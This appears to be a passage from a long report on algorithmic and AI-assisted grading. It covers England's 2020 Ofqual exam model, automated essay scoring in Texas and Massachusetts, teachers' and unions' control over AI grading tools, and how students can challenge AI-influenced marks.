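Even a trial of this size may not settle the question. Kisfalusi and colleagues report that earlier experiments found a penalty for minority names of between 0.01 and 0.12 standard deviations. If the 1,000 teachers without AI were split evenly between two kinds of name, the margin of error on their name gap would be about 0.12. The margin on how much the untrained chatbot changed that gap would be about 0.18, and the margin for the fair assistant would be wider because only 500 teachers would use it. The trial could therefore detect a large effect of AI on bias, but if AI completely removed a bias as small as those in earlier experiments, the trial could easily miss it.

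## What happened when exam authorities relied on algorithms for grades?

In 2020, the government cancelled England's summer exams because of COVID-19, so students needed another way to get their A levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Some schools grade more generously than others, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to even out the differences. The model was a fixed rule that could be calculated by hand, not AI in the modern sense, and it did not read any student's work. But the model, rather than teachers, determined most final grades across England.

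### What teachers submitted

For each subject, each school gave the exam boards the grade it judged each student would most likely have got in the exam, and its ranking of all its students in that subject.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use teachers' grades. Nearly all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Using teachers' predictions would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year. Ofqual also had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a student at a strict school could have lost a university place to an equally good student at a generous one.

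Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings but, except in small classes, replaced their grades with calculated ones. Under Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), exam boards had to follow the calculation, so they couldn't make an exception for a student whose calculated grade they thought was wrong.

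### How the model set a school's grades

For each grade in a subject, the model predicted the share of a school's students who would get that grade or a higher one:

P = (1 − r) × c + r × (c + q − p)

This simplifies to:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- P is the predicted share for this year's students at the school.
- c is the share of the school's students who got that grade or higher in the previous three years.
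- q is the share of this year's students who would get it if they did as well as students across the country with similar GCSE results (from exams they took at about 16).
- p is the same national prediction for the school's past students.
- r is the share of students whose GCSE records the boards could find, either this year or in the past, whichever is lower.

To work out p and q, the boards sorted A-level students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE results and calculated how often each band had earned each grade. In Ofqual's published example table, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band.

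Each school therefore got roughly its own past results, adjusted up or down if that year's students had done better or worse at GCSE than earlier ones. The boards then gave out the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

### A strong student at a weak school

Suppose Amina is in an A-level class of 20. None of her school's last 60 students in the subject earned an A or A*, and eight earned a B. Her GCSE results put her in the second-highest band, while her classmates and the school's past students are all in the fifth. The boards have GCSE records for all of this year's 20 students and 54 of the past 60, so r is 0.9. Her teacher ranks her first and submits an A*.

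Using Ofqual's example table for the national figures, the model gives:

| Grade or higher | School's past results (c) | Prediction for past students (p) | Prediction for this year's students (q) | Result (P) | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1, so none |
| A | 0% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 1.7% | 0.3, so none |
| B | 13.3% | 26.3% | 28.9% | 15.6% | 3.1, so three |

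Amina gets the best grade available, a B, which is two grades below the A* her teacher submitted. The calculation doesn't use the teacher's grade. In a final step, the boards moved the grade boundaries to match a national prediction. This might have raised a student in Amina's position to an A, but it could not have raised her to an A*.

Her GCSE results help her only a little, because she is one of 20 students in the boards' calculation of q. If she had been in the top band, the expected number of As in the class would have been about 0.65, which rounds up to one, so she would have got an A. At a school where a fifth of past students had earned an A*, she would have got an A* by ranking first, with the same GCSE results. The model therefore most disadvantaged students who were much better than their school's past students, especially if they had improved since their GCSEs.

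The same rule could fail the student ranked last. In Ofqual's worked example, the last of 35 students is ungraded because about 3% of the predicted results fall below the lowest pass. The student would be ungraded whatever grade the teacher had submitted.

### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

The past results of a very small class are too erratic to predict this year's. If a school has had four students of Latin in three years, their grades reveal little about the fifth. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each entry with an average that gives more weight to the smaller of two numbers:

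H = 1 / (0.5/students this year + 0.5/students in past years)

Students got their teachers' grades if H was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the boards blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10. A school with eight students this year and 24 in the past has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the model's for 70%.

This rule favoured some subjects. About 70% of schools offering German had few enough entrants to keep their teachers' grades outright, compared with 9% for maths. Among students with GCSE records, the share getting an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above Ofqual's statistical prediction in German and 0.4 points above it in maths.

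Ofqual had expected generous results in small classes. It could have kept national results level by lowering grades in large classes, but decided against it because this would have penalised those students for other schools' generous grading. Students in large classes were still at a disadvantage when competing for university places.

The uneven treatment is also visible in the results by type of school:

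| Type of school | A or above in 2019 | A or above under the model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-charging) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| State selective | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Small classes probably explain much of the independent schools' gain. Ofqual's attribution of the differences between school types to normal variation is not very convincing, because the changes were spread over 4.4 points in 2020, compared with 2.7 the year before. The contrast between independent and comprehensive schools is weaker than it looks, though, since the share of top grades rose by about a tenth in both. Colleges were the clearest losers, as many of them teach large groups and so had little protection from the model.

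### The lowered grades and the reversal

The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6% of all submitted grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and raised 2.2%.

Ofqual correctly emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student can lose a university place over one grade, and most students take three A levels. If each of a student's grades had been lowered independently of the others, 77% of students taking three A levels would have had at least one grade lowered. The real figure was probably smaller, because the reductions must have clustered in certain schools.

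The results caused a public outcry, and later in August Ofqual told the boards to reissue the grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* attributes the withdrawal to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that all four UK nations had combined teachers' judgements with past results in similar ways.

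### Was the model or the teachers more biased by social class?

Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) divides students into thirds by neighbourhood deprivation. The model reduced the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest third and 8.3 points for the richest. It reduced the share at A* more for the richest third (5.9 points) than for the poorest (4.2 points).

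These figures make the model look biased against poorer students at C and in their favour at A*. But percentage points can mislead here. Teachers had put 89% of the richest third's grades at C or above, which left little room for generosity, so the model had less to remove. Comparing odds makes some allowance for this:

odds = share who got the grade / share who did not

The last two rows below show the odds for the richest third divided by the odds for the poorest third. A value of 1 would mean equal odds.

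| Gap between richest and poorest thirds | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above, percentage points | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| C or above, percentage points | 7.6 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| A or above, ratio of odds | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.49 |
| C or above, ratio of odds | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.45 |

In percentage points, the model had the smaller gap at A and the teachers had the smaller gap at C, but the reverse was true in odds. The differences in odds are small, and both methods gave slightly narrower gaps than the 2019 exams, so these figures don't establish that either the teachers or the model was more biased by social class.

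Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020), in *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, compared the 2020 grades with past patterns. They found that the model would have kept the usual relationships between students' backgrounds and their results more closely than the teachers' grades did. This counts in the model's favour only if those relationships were fair, and there were no exam scripts from 2020 to show what students deserved.

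Stratton, Zanini and Noden found in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than earlier results. Grades rose relatively more at schools in the most deprived areas, and slightly more at independent schools than at other types. But the student and school characteristics they examined, apart from earlier results, together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades. These reassuring findings come from Ofqual, which designed the model, or from researchers using its data.

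Averages by neighbourhood also can't show what happened to students like Amina. Among students in the top third for GCSE results, those from the poorest neighbourhoods got an A or above in 44.8% of their grades in 2019 and 48.6% under the model. So the model didn't generally hold back strong students from poor areas. But Amina's problem was her school's past results, and a school with a weak record in one subject can be in any kind of neighbourhood. A better test would compare equally strong students at schools with good and bad records.

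### Machine scoring in Texas

US states instead use software to score students' written answers in state tests. Texas's redesigned test, STAAR, has six to seven times as many questions that need a written answer as the old version. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, because an automated scoring engine would do much of the scoring. The state had built the engine from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. A spokesperson told The Gatesville Messenger that the new system was faster and cheaper.

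The hybrid system began in December 2023. The engine scores each answer first, and the Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of them to human scorers, whose marks it uses to monitor the engine. It sends some of these because the engine has low confidence in its score. Up to three-quarters of answers therefore get no human reading unless somebody requests one. However, people score all answers in Spanish, according to The Dallas Express.

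The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* concludes that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. It also reports that the engine performed poorly on low-confidence answers, which is a good reason to send them to human scorers. Every question met the state's criteria across the full sample, but this doesn't show whether a smaller group, such as English language learners, loses marks.

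### The dispute over zeros

Many districts became suspicious when they saw how many students scored zero. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that about eight in ten answers on the high-school English II test got zero in autumn 2023, compared with about a quarter that spring, when people scored all the answers. Dallas's superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of her students were getting zeros on written answers, depending on their grade level.

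The autumn comparison is weak evidence against the engine. State officials replied that many autumn candidates were retaking a test they had failed, so lower scores were expected. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional support centres for schools, adds that students had written off-topic answers or hadn't answered the question.

Zeros had also risen before the engine came into use. Texas Public Radio (2024) reports that about 54% of Houston fourth-graders scored zero on the written part in 2023, when the redesigned test went fully online, up from about 5% in 2021. This suggests that the new format, or learning lost in the pandemic, caused many of the zeros, though the engine could have added more. The best check would be for people to score a random sample of the zeros without seeing the machine's marks.

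Rescoring requests provide some evidence, but only about answers that schools chose to submit. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that scores rose on about a third of the tests Dallas submitted. Across the state, schools requested rescoring for roughly 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests from one school year, and nearly 6,200 of those scores (about 28%) changed. The agency replied that the tests with added points were a small fraction of the total and that it remained confident in its scoring. A group of districts had already sued, arguing that AI scoring made the test invalid.

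Neither the 28% nor the small share measures how often the engine is wrong. Schools presumably asked about the scores they doubted most, so 28% is probably too high for tests in general. The 6,200 doesn't show the total number of mistakes, because nobody rescored the other tests on request. The state also doesn't lower a score after a request, so if a second marker randomly gave a quarter of answers more points and a quarter fewer, a quarter of the scores would rise and none would fall, even though the first scores were right on average. Some scores would rise in the same way if humans had done the first scoring.

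Rescoring on request can also create inequality, as in the invented school where only confident families queried their marks. In Texas, families can't submit the request form themselves and must go through the district's testing coordinator. A district like Dallas, which requested rescoring for thousands of tests, may recover more points than a small district whose tests were scored just as badly.

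In August 2026, Texas corrected a much larger number of scores that did not involve the AI engine. The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts reviewed very short typed answers, such as a single word or number. The fixed rules for scoring these questions could reject "ferst" when the answer was "first", so replacing the AI engine with simpler software would not have prevented these errors. The correction raised the state's ratings of nine schools and five districts. Five failing years in a row can lead to a state takeover.

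### The scoring error in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses both people and machines to score its state test, the MCAS. According to *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, from the state education department (DESE), software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people check 10% of them. Every grade 10 essay gets one machine score and one human score.

In 2025, a technical fault led the software to mis-score about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in the preliminary results in mid-July. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of a Boston.com story, the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, then regraded three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

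The state's contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, checked random batches of others, and had fixed the problem by early August. The state said the error affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but that seems to be an understatement, since 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

The routine human checks should have had a chance to catch the fault. If people read a random 10% of essays, they would have seen about 140 faulty ones among about 75,000 checked essays, or fewer than one in 500. That is too few to noticeably change the average agreement between people and the machine. An alarm for any essay where the human and machine scores differed by six points or more would have been more useful than an average. The counts by district don't show whether the fault affected some groups of students more than others.

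Other states rely on similar checks. The newsletter ClassCloud reported in 2026 that New Jersey's contractor expected to send only about a quarter of answers to people. A state official said that machines alone had scored about 90% of essays the year before.

### Who could see the error and who could fix it

In England, teachers could not tell students their submitted grades before results day, so few students could object in advance. Once results came out, a school could compare its submitted grades with the final ones and immediately see which had been lowered. But the appeals process Stratton and colleagues describe covered mistakes in the data or in how the boards had allocated grades. If the boards had Amina's data right and applied the formula correctly, her school had no such mistake to report. Only the regulator and the government could change the formula itself.

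| Case | Who could see a problem | Who could change the score | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2020 | Schools and students, after the results came out | Ofqual and the government | Every student whose teacher's grade was higher |
| Texas, rescoring requests | Schools that read their students' answers | The state, if a district asked | Students whose district asked and whose score rose |
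| Texas, 2026 review | The state's own experts | The state, without a request | About 27,200 students |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | A teacher and her district | The state and its contractor | Students with any of the essays found to be faulty |

Ofqual used its model to overrule teachers on their own students' grades. The US scoring engines mostly replaced temporary scorers who had never met the students, so they took less authority away from classroom teachers. But with fewer human scorers, more of the checking falls to teachers, who can recognise that a zero doesn't fit a student's usual work but can't change the score.

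A correction reaches more students when the authority looks for others with the same problem. In Massachusetts, one teacher's report led to a search that found about 1,400 incorrectly scored essays in 145 districts. In Texas, districts had to request second readings themselves. They did so for roughly 21,600 tests, and nearly 6,200 scores changed. Students whose districts did not ask got no second reading through that process.

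## Who controls the grade in an AI-assisted classroom?

Ofqual's model took the final decision on grades away from teachers. In classrooms, teachers usually keep that decision, because they can change a mark before the student sees it. But a grade also depends on many other decisions, and the teacher may have had little influence over them.

### The decisions behind one grade

The English teacher with 150 essays approves every grade herself. The table shows who typically makes the decisions behind each one.

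| Decision | Who usually makes it | How it can change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The teacher or an exam body, sometimes from an AI draft | It sets what earns marks |
| Model and hidden instructions | The vendor | An update can make all the marking harsher |
| Default score | The tool, under the vendor's settings | It stands unless somebody changes it |
| What appears first | The vendor's designers | A score shown above the essay becomes the starting point |
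| Time for review | The school, through class sizes and timetables | It limits how much of the work the teacher can read |
| Release to the student | The teacher, or the software if return is automatic | After release, a correction means taking back a grade |
| Answering for mistakes | The teacher | She has to defend a mark that she may not be able to explain |

Hidden instructions are text that a vendor adds to a teacher's request before it reaches the model. They might tell the model to sound encouraging or give few top scores, and the teacher normally can't read them.

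The default score can matter even to a teacher who reads every essay. Few people would reopen a grade over a trivial disagreement, so suppose that she changes a draft only when it is at least two points from the mark she would have given:

final grade = draft score, if |her mark − draft score| < 2

final grade = her mark, otherwise

A low override rate can't show who is in control. Suppose also that the drafts used to match her own marks, and that the vendor's latest update lowers every draft by one point. That difference is too small for her to change any of the drafts, so all 150 grades fall by a point. The school's records show no overrides, just as they would if she and the tool agreed on every grade.

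This example is generous to the teacher, because it assumes that the draft doesn't influence her reading, although it seems to have had that effect in the Greek experiment. It also assumes that she has time to read. With three free hours for the 150 essays, she has 72 seconds for each, but a 500-word essay takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

### What 19 teachers did with AI rubrics, comments and scores

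The University of Washington pilot by Tian and colleagues gives some idea of how teachers divide grading with an AI tool. Nineteen teachers in the Puget Sound region tried the grading feature of Colleague AI, a platform that can draft a rubric, score work against it and write comments. The researchers asked them to set two assessments that fit their normal teaching. Students in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work, and 13 of the teachers returned a survey.

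More than 60% of the teachers who answered found the AI-drafted rubrics usable. Most made minor changes and nobody made major ones. About a quarter never tried the rubrics, and 7%, or roughly one teacher, found them unusable. Tian and colleagues take the minor changes as a sign that teachers wouldn't accept AI content without review. But a teacher who adjusts only a few phrases has also accepted most of the AI's criteria for awarding marks.

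In the survey, 57% of teachers called the comments clear and actionable, 24% called them vague or unhelpful, and 18% called them incorrect or misleading. In interviews, teachers often praised the comments as a first draft that showed what students had misunderstood.

The teachers had more specific complaints about the scores. A marine biology teacher set an assessment worth 10 points, and the tool marked some students out of 20. An engineering teacher found that the tool deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. An English teacher's students asked why their comments were so positive when their scores were low.

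The teachers may have trusted the AI's comments more than its scores partly because comments are easier to fix. A teacher can delete a bad sentence from a comment and keep the rest, but has to replace a wrong score entirely. Mistakes in scores are also easier to notice. A mark out of 20 is obviously wrong for a 10-point task, while a comment that leaves out the most useful advice can still read well. The teachers' greater trust in comments is therefore weak evidence that the comments were better.

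The evidence of distrust is fairly thin. When the researchers counted themes in what teachers said and wrote, inconsistent grading came up twice, the need for human oversight 10 times and trouble setting up the tool 29 times. Distrust also didn't stop classrooms from using the scores. In the median classroom, the software scored 92% of submitted student work, although students as well as teachers could start the AI grading.

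Tian and colleagues conclude that teachers did not treat the AI's output as final. They don't report how many scores the teachers changed, so the pilot can't show how often the AI's score became the grade. The teachers were volunteers, and two of the paper's seven authors work for the company Hensun Innovation.

### A comment the teacher had never seen

Swanson (2026), in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, describes having far more control than those teachers did. He teaches engineering, and in 2024 he came back from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. He built his own grading assistant and spent hours tuning it to his assignments and rubrics. He also added a feature that could automatically send a student a grade and comment before he had looked at either.

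A student later came to Swanson, pleased with an encouraging comment that had motivated him to redo an assignment. Swanson hadn't written the comment or even seen it. It had helped the student, and a test of the tool's accuracy would have found no fault in it. But Swanson was troubled that the comment had been presented to the student as his judgement when he hadn't made one. He had also missed the chance to learn that this student responded well to encouragement.

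In April 2026 Swanson removed automatic return. The tool now puts its draft grades and comments on a dashboard, where he can edit, override, reject or return them in one pass. He believes a teacher who approves a score at a glance, without checking the work against the rubric, hasn't reviewed it.

This gave him back the decision to release a grade, but he still sees the AI's draft before forming his own view. He gives no figures for how long he spends on each piece or how many drafts he changes. At one minute each, 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours. He says the tool has sometimes deducted points because a screenshot cut off part of the work or the handwriting was faint, and that students pointed this out. If that happened after he introduced the dashboard, his review missed the mistakes.

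His tool has also changed what he grades. It requires a rubric, which daily practice work rarely had, and it drafts grades and comments for work that used to get only credit or no credit. Students get clearer expectations and more advice, but they may also find that more of their practice is now judged for quality.

Swanson could remove automatic return because he had built the software. A teacher whose school has bought a similar product can turn it off only if the vendor provides a setting for that and the school lets her use it.

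### Do teachers lose the skill of marking?

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of use or, for a new teacher, never developing it. To measure it, researchers would have to test teachers without the tool, before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar teachers who marked by hand:

deskilling effect = change in unaided accuracy among AI users − change in unaided accuracy among hand markers

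Suppose two groups of new teachers start with a QWK of 0.60 against a panel of experts. After a year, those who mark by hand reach 0.72 and those who use AI reach 0.63. A before-and-after comparison of the AI users would find no harm because they improved, but the effect of using AI is 0.03 − 0.12, or −0.09. The AI users missed most of the progress they would have made by marking by hand. A full study would also test whether teachers can still write useful comments and notice what a class has misunderstood.

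The fear of deskilling is well documented. For *‘They want You to Read Their Work’*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers in England about AI feedback. Several worried that colleagues would stop using their professional judgement, or that new teachers would never develop any. One, who taught more than 120 pupils in a single year group, admitted they would probably rely on such a tool too much.

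These were predictions, not observations. The researchers had mainly recruited teachers with little or no experience of AI. The teachers discussed a demonstration tool that commented on the spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary of eight- and nine-year-olds, and four of the teachers hadn't looked at the tool before the interview.

Vinci, Agrati and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence as a catalyst for transformative assessment*, surveyed 662 trainee teachers at two Italian universities in spring 2025. On ten-point scales, the trainees averaged 6.0 for comfort with AI tools but 4.8 for trust in AI to support assessment. In their written answers, many wanted the final judgement to stay human. These results don't show how trainees' marking changes once they use AI.

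The Teacher Task Force's *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence* warns that teachers risk losing essential skills if they hand over planning and feedback to AI. It also describes the evidence that AI benefits teaching as weak.

None of these three sources measured marking skill. Experiments on deference don't measure it either, because the teachers could see the machine's suggestion while marking. A teacher who accepts a wrong grade from the machine might mark the same work correctly without it. The novices who improved in Xiao and colleagues' experiment also had the LLM's help at the time. Deskilling through AI marking is plausible, particularly for new teachers, but it needs a test of the kind described above.

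### The case that AI strengthens teachers

Marking by hand also has drawbacks. Doyle and colleagues cite estimates that teachers in England spend more than six hours a week on it. They also cite a study in which one extra weekly hour of marking was associated with a larger fall in wellbeing than four extra hours of teaching. A primary teacher in their interviews hoped that a tool would do the assessing and leave more time to teach. An English teacher in the Washington pilot usually took two or three weeks to return written work, by which time a class may have moved on.

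A second opinion from AI could also improve a teacher's own judgement, though some fear AI will erode it. One of Doyle and colleagues' interviewees described a meeting at which experienced teachers from across a city couldn't agree on the level of pupils' writing. Another thought a tool could help teachers who move to a new year group learn what standard to expect.

But using the tool for a second opinion saves less time, because the teacher has to mark each essay before looking at the tool's score, and forming a view of the essay is most of the work. Two of the English interviewees expected to reread everything themselves and doubted that they would save much time. It is safest to save time on other parts of the job, such as typing up comments that the teacher has already decided to make.

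### Who chooses the tool

Many teachers have no choice about which system they use. *Bargaining for the future*, an article by the American Federation of Teachers union, describes how the school district in St. Paul, Minnesota, adopted a phonics programme with an AI component. Teachers have to give a spelling test and enter the results, and the tool then groups students by their mistakes and suggests what to teach them. One teacher objected that working out the groups and what to teach them was the teacher's job. The local union's president was most bothered that the system was compulsory.

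US school districts have long treated technology as a "management right", so administrators can choose it without negotiating. The AFT argues that this made sense for laptops but not for software that affects how people teach. The St. Paul union won a clause that involves teachers directly in selecting, buying and assessing new tools. The district also can't discipline, transfer or decline to renew an educator based solely on AI-generated data.

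The union did less well on jobs. It had asked the district not to cut positions, hours or pay because of AI, but the final clause only rules out eliminating staff as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting AI. The district could therefore still leave a post empty when somebody retires.

Being involved in a purchase also gives teachers much less power than being able to stop one. A toolkit from the AFT (2026) quotes a 2025 agreement with the Heartland Faculty Association, under which a committee reviews any proposed AI tool or policy for grading and makes formal recommendations. The college must show the committee its vendor contracts on request, which is useful because they could reveal what a tool is meant to do and what data it collects. But the quoted clause doesn't oblige the college to follow the committee's advice.

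Other union documents ask for more than these contracts deliver. The California Federation of Teachers (CFT, 2024) asked for human oversight of all grading tools and a right to refuse AI without reprisals. In *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, Kresge, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose an elected board of faculty, staff and students that could veto education technology purchases. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) goes further and calls for keeping AI out of public education until its risks are fully understood. These are bargaining positions, so they are better evidence of what unions want than of the protections teachers have.

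### Bigger marking loads and strikes

A school could use the time an AI grading tool saves to give teachers more work. If, for example, the tool cuts the time per essay from ten minutes to four, 150 essays take 10 hours instead of 25. The school could then assign the teacher 375 essays, which would fill the 25 hours again. If she later stopped trusting the tool, grading them all by hand would take more than 62 hours. She could still override any score, but she would no longer have time to grade without the tool's drafts.

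Doyle and colleagues warn school leaders not to fill the saved time with other tasks, and the CFT wanted contracts to identify workload changes that result from generative AI. These concerns aren't evidence that any employer has used the saved time to raise marking loads. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) reports that AI has increased faculty workload, but it attributes the increase to the extra steps staff take to protect academic integrity and help students who arrive less prepared, rather than to having to grade more essays because a tool is available.

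AI could also weaken teachers' bargaining power if an employer can use it to keep courses running during a strike. In 2024, a Boston University dean suggested in an email that professors use AI to manage discussion and lab sections during a graduate assistants' strike. *Boston U. Denies AI Will Replace Teaching Assistants on Strike* raises the possibility that the suggestion hardened the union's opposition. In Times Higher Education's *US university suggests AI could help offset striking instructors*, a spokesperson said that neither the dean nor the university believed AI could replace its teaching assistants.

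The dean's reported suggestion didn't mention grading. But grading would be easier to hand to software than a lab session, and withholding marks is one of the few ways teaching staff can put pressure on a university. Staff at other universities are now bargaining over AI. University of Sydney staff demanded protections against it, among other things, in a 24-hour strike in October 2026, according to NTEU NSW's *University of Sydney Staff on Strike as Management Drags Feet* (2026). Franklin (2026), in *Professor Claude?*, reports that unions at the University of Pittsburgh are seeking contract protections.

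### Agreements between unions and AI companies

The AFT has also negotiated with vendors. In September 2026, the union and New York City's United Federation of Teachers announced a safety and privacy standard with Microsoft, which US school districts can add to their contracts from November. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* summarises ten protections, including human review of high-risk decisions, a ban on training AI models on student data (with a narrow exception for safety and security), and customer control over important new features.

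The two unions signed a similar agreement with Anthropic in November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agreement keeps educators in charge of "instructional and other consequential decisions". It applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use its AI tool for educators, Claude for Teachers.

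These terms could limit what vendors do with student data, but it is less clear how much they protect a teacher's control over grades. Microsoft's fact sheet doesn't mention grades, so it is unclear whether an ordinary classroom mark is a high-risk decision. It also doesn't specify whether an update that makes marking harsher would count as a new feature. A teacher who approved 150 drafts in an afternoon might well satisfy a requirement for human review. According to the AFT's announcement, school districts can end an agreement or seek damages under the Microsoft standard, so a teacher who spots a problem has to persuade her employer to act.

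Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) welcomes the privacy standards. But Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, hopes the deal won't mislead schools into thinking the products are safe and effective, or persuade politicians that they don't need to legislate.

The AFT partners with the same companies, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the National Academy for AI Instruction, a $23 million programme that offers free AI courses to all AFT members. The academy's chief executive, Rob Weil, is also a director at the union and supplied the sample contract language that the St. Paul local used. The AFT (2025) concedes that members have valid concerns about data privacy, job security and the role of profit, but argues that educators should help shape AI, not just react to it.

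Teachers gain training that many of their employers don't provide. But a union may be less critical of companies it depends on, or its courses may teach members how to use the partners' products but little about when to refuse them. The partnership did not stop the AFT's president from calling in May 2026 for wide restrictions on students' use of technology and AI in class (Sparks, 2026). But those proposals mainly concern tools that students use, so they are weak evidence of whether the union would oppose its partners over a tool that helps teachers grade.

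## What can a student do about a grade that AI helped to set?

Union contracts and vendor agreements give teachers some say over grading tools, but students aren't party to them. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2025) asked current and recent university students in China and Australia to finish stories about Charlie, whose university has brought AI into the classroom.

In the story openings, cameras recognise Charlie's face and emotions and track his eyes, and the system reports to his teacher whether he seems confused or confident. It also keeps a profile of his learning, predicts whether he will fail, assesses his homework and alerts teachers when he needs help. Participants spent five to ten minutes writing what happened next. The researchers received 71 stories, set aside six unfinished ones and grouped the ideas in the other 65 into themes.

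### A "verdict before trial"

The writers commonly wanted teachers to have the last word because they expected the system to misread people. In one story, the system reports that a student is bored when he is tired from a late shift. In another, a sick student comes to every class and gets excellent grades but receives the lowest score for class performance. One writer imagined a professor who notices that a student with a mediocre class rating has an impressive exam result, finds out how the system works and invites the student to explain.

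Other writers doubted that teachers would stay so independent. One compared AI analysis to a "verdict before trial", since a teacher may see a predicted low grade before assessing the student's ability. Others feared that the teacher would then lose confidence in the student or treat them differently. In the story most directly about grades, a professor called Chris refuses a student's request for a higher score. The system's data support him, and he feels more justified because the decision no longer rests on his judgement alone.

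A teacher's marks and an AI's predictions may reinforce each other to the student's disadvantage. A low prediction can lead the teacher to expect weak work and give a borderline answer a low mark, which then feeds into the next prediction. If the student complains, the teacher can cite the system as a second opinion, even though its prediction had already influenced the teacher's mark.

A teacher's agreement with an AI tool's mark is weaker evidence for that mark if the teacher saw it first. Suppose the tool marks one essay in ten too harshly, and a teacher working alone would do the same. If their mistakes were independent, both would be too harsh on 1% of essays, so agreement would be good evidence for a mark. If the teacher sees the tool's mark first and lets half of its harsh marks stand, both are too harsh on 5%. If a student complains, the school can say in either case that two markers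 agreed.

Not all the stories were hostile. Some writers saw AI as an impartial third party that would stop teachers playing favourites, or hoped it would draw attention to shy students who were struggling. Only three suggested that the AI itself might be unintentionally biased. Several expected students to hide their confusion from the cameras or exaggerate it to get help, which would make the data less useful to everyone in a dispute.

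Fiction of this kind shows which harms people can imagine, but not how often they happen. The first opening used the word "surveillance", and Han and colleagues accept that their wording may have encouraged negative stories. Some participants had taught, including the one who invented Chris, so the stories don't reflect only students' views. A system that watches faces is also very different from one that marks essays.

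### What students think of AI marking

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, cites more direct evidence, from studies in which South African and South Korean students distrusted AI as a grader. He also cites research suggesting that students find AI tools unreliable, though nearly all use them, and that they miss empathy and a personal touch in AI feedback.

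Students tend to be vehemently opposed when they are asked in surveys whether academics should be able to use AI in marking, according to Jim Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026). Dickinson gives these answers little weight because the questions don't specify what kind of marking they mean, whether a person takes part or whether marks would become more consistent. His objection is fair, and half of students were in favour in the Latin American survey described earlier, which was about feedback.

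### Following one essay through a challenge

To contest a grade effectively, a student needs to know that AI helped to set it, see the reasons for it, reach a person who will take a fresh look at the work, and have a remedy if the mark is wrong. For example, the student from the start of this report, whom we can call Omar, found a 3 out of 6 and four sentences of advice on his school's website. Suppose his essay deserves a 5, but the tool marked it down because the upload cut off the second page.

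Only the teacher's name appears beside Omar's grade. He could complain that a 3 is too low, but he has no reason to ask whether the marker had the whole essay. He asks his teacher directly how she set the grade, and only then learns that an AI tool drafted it.

The comment tells Omar to add evidence from the text, and he can respond by pointing to two quotations on the second page. A score of 3 without a comment would have given him nothing to answer. But an LLM's reasons can also mislead, because it generates a plausible comment that may not describe what produced the score. Joanna Williamson (2026) warns in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that even specialised methods for explaining AI systems can produce misleading explanations. Omar therefore needs the rubric and his own essay as well as the comment.

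His teacher offers to look again. If she can see the 3 as she rereads the essay, she may correct only part of the error, as the teachers in the Greek experiment did. A colleague who gets a complete copy and the rubric, but isn't shown the 3, gives the essay a 5.

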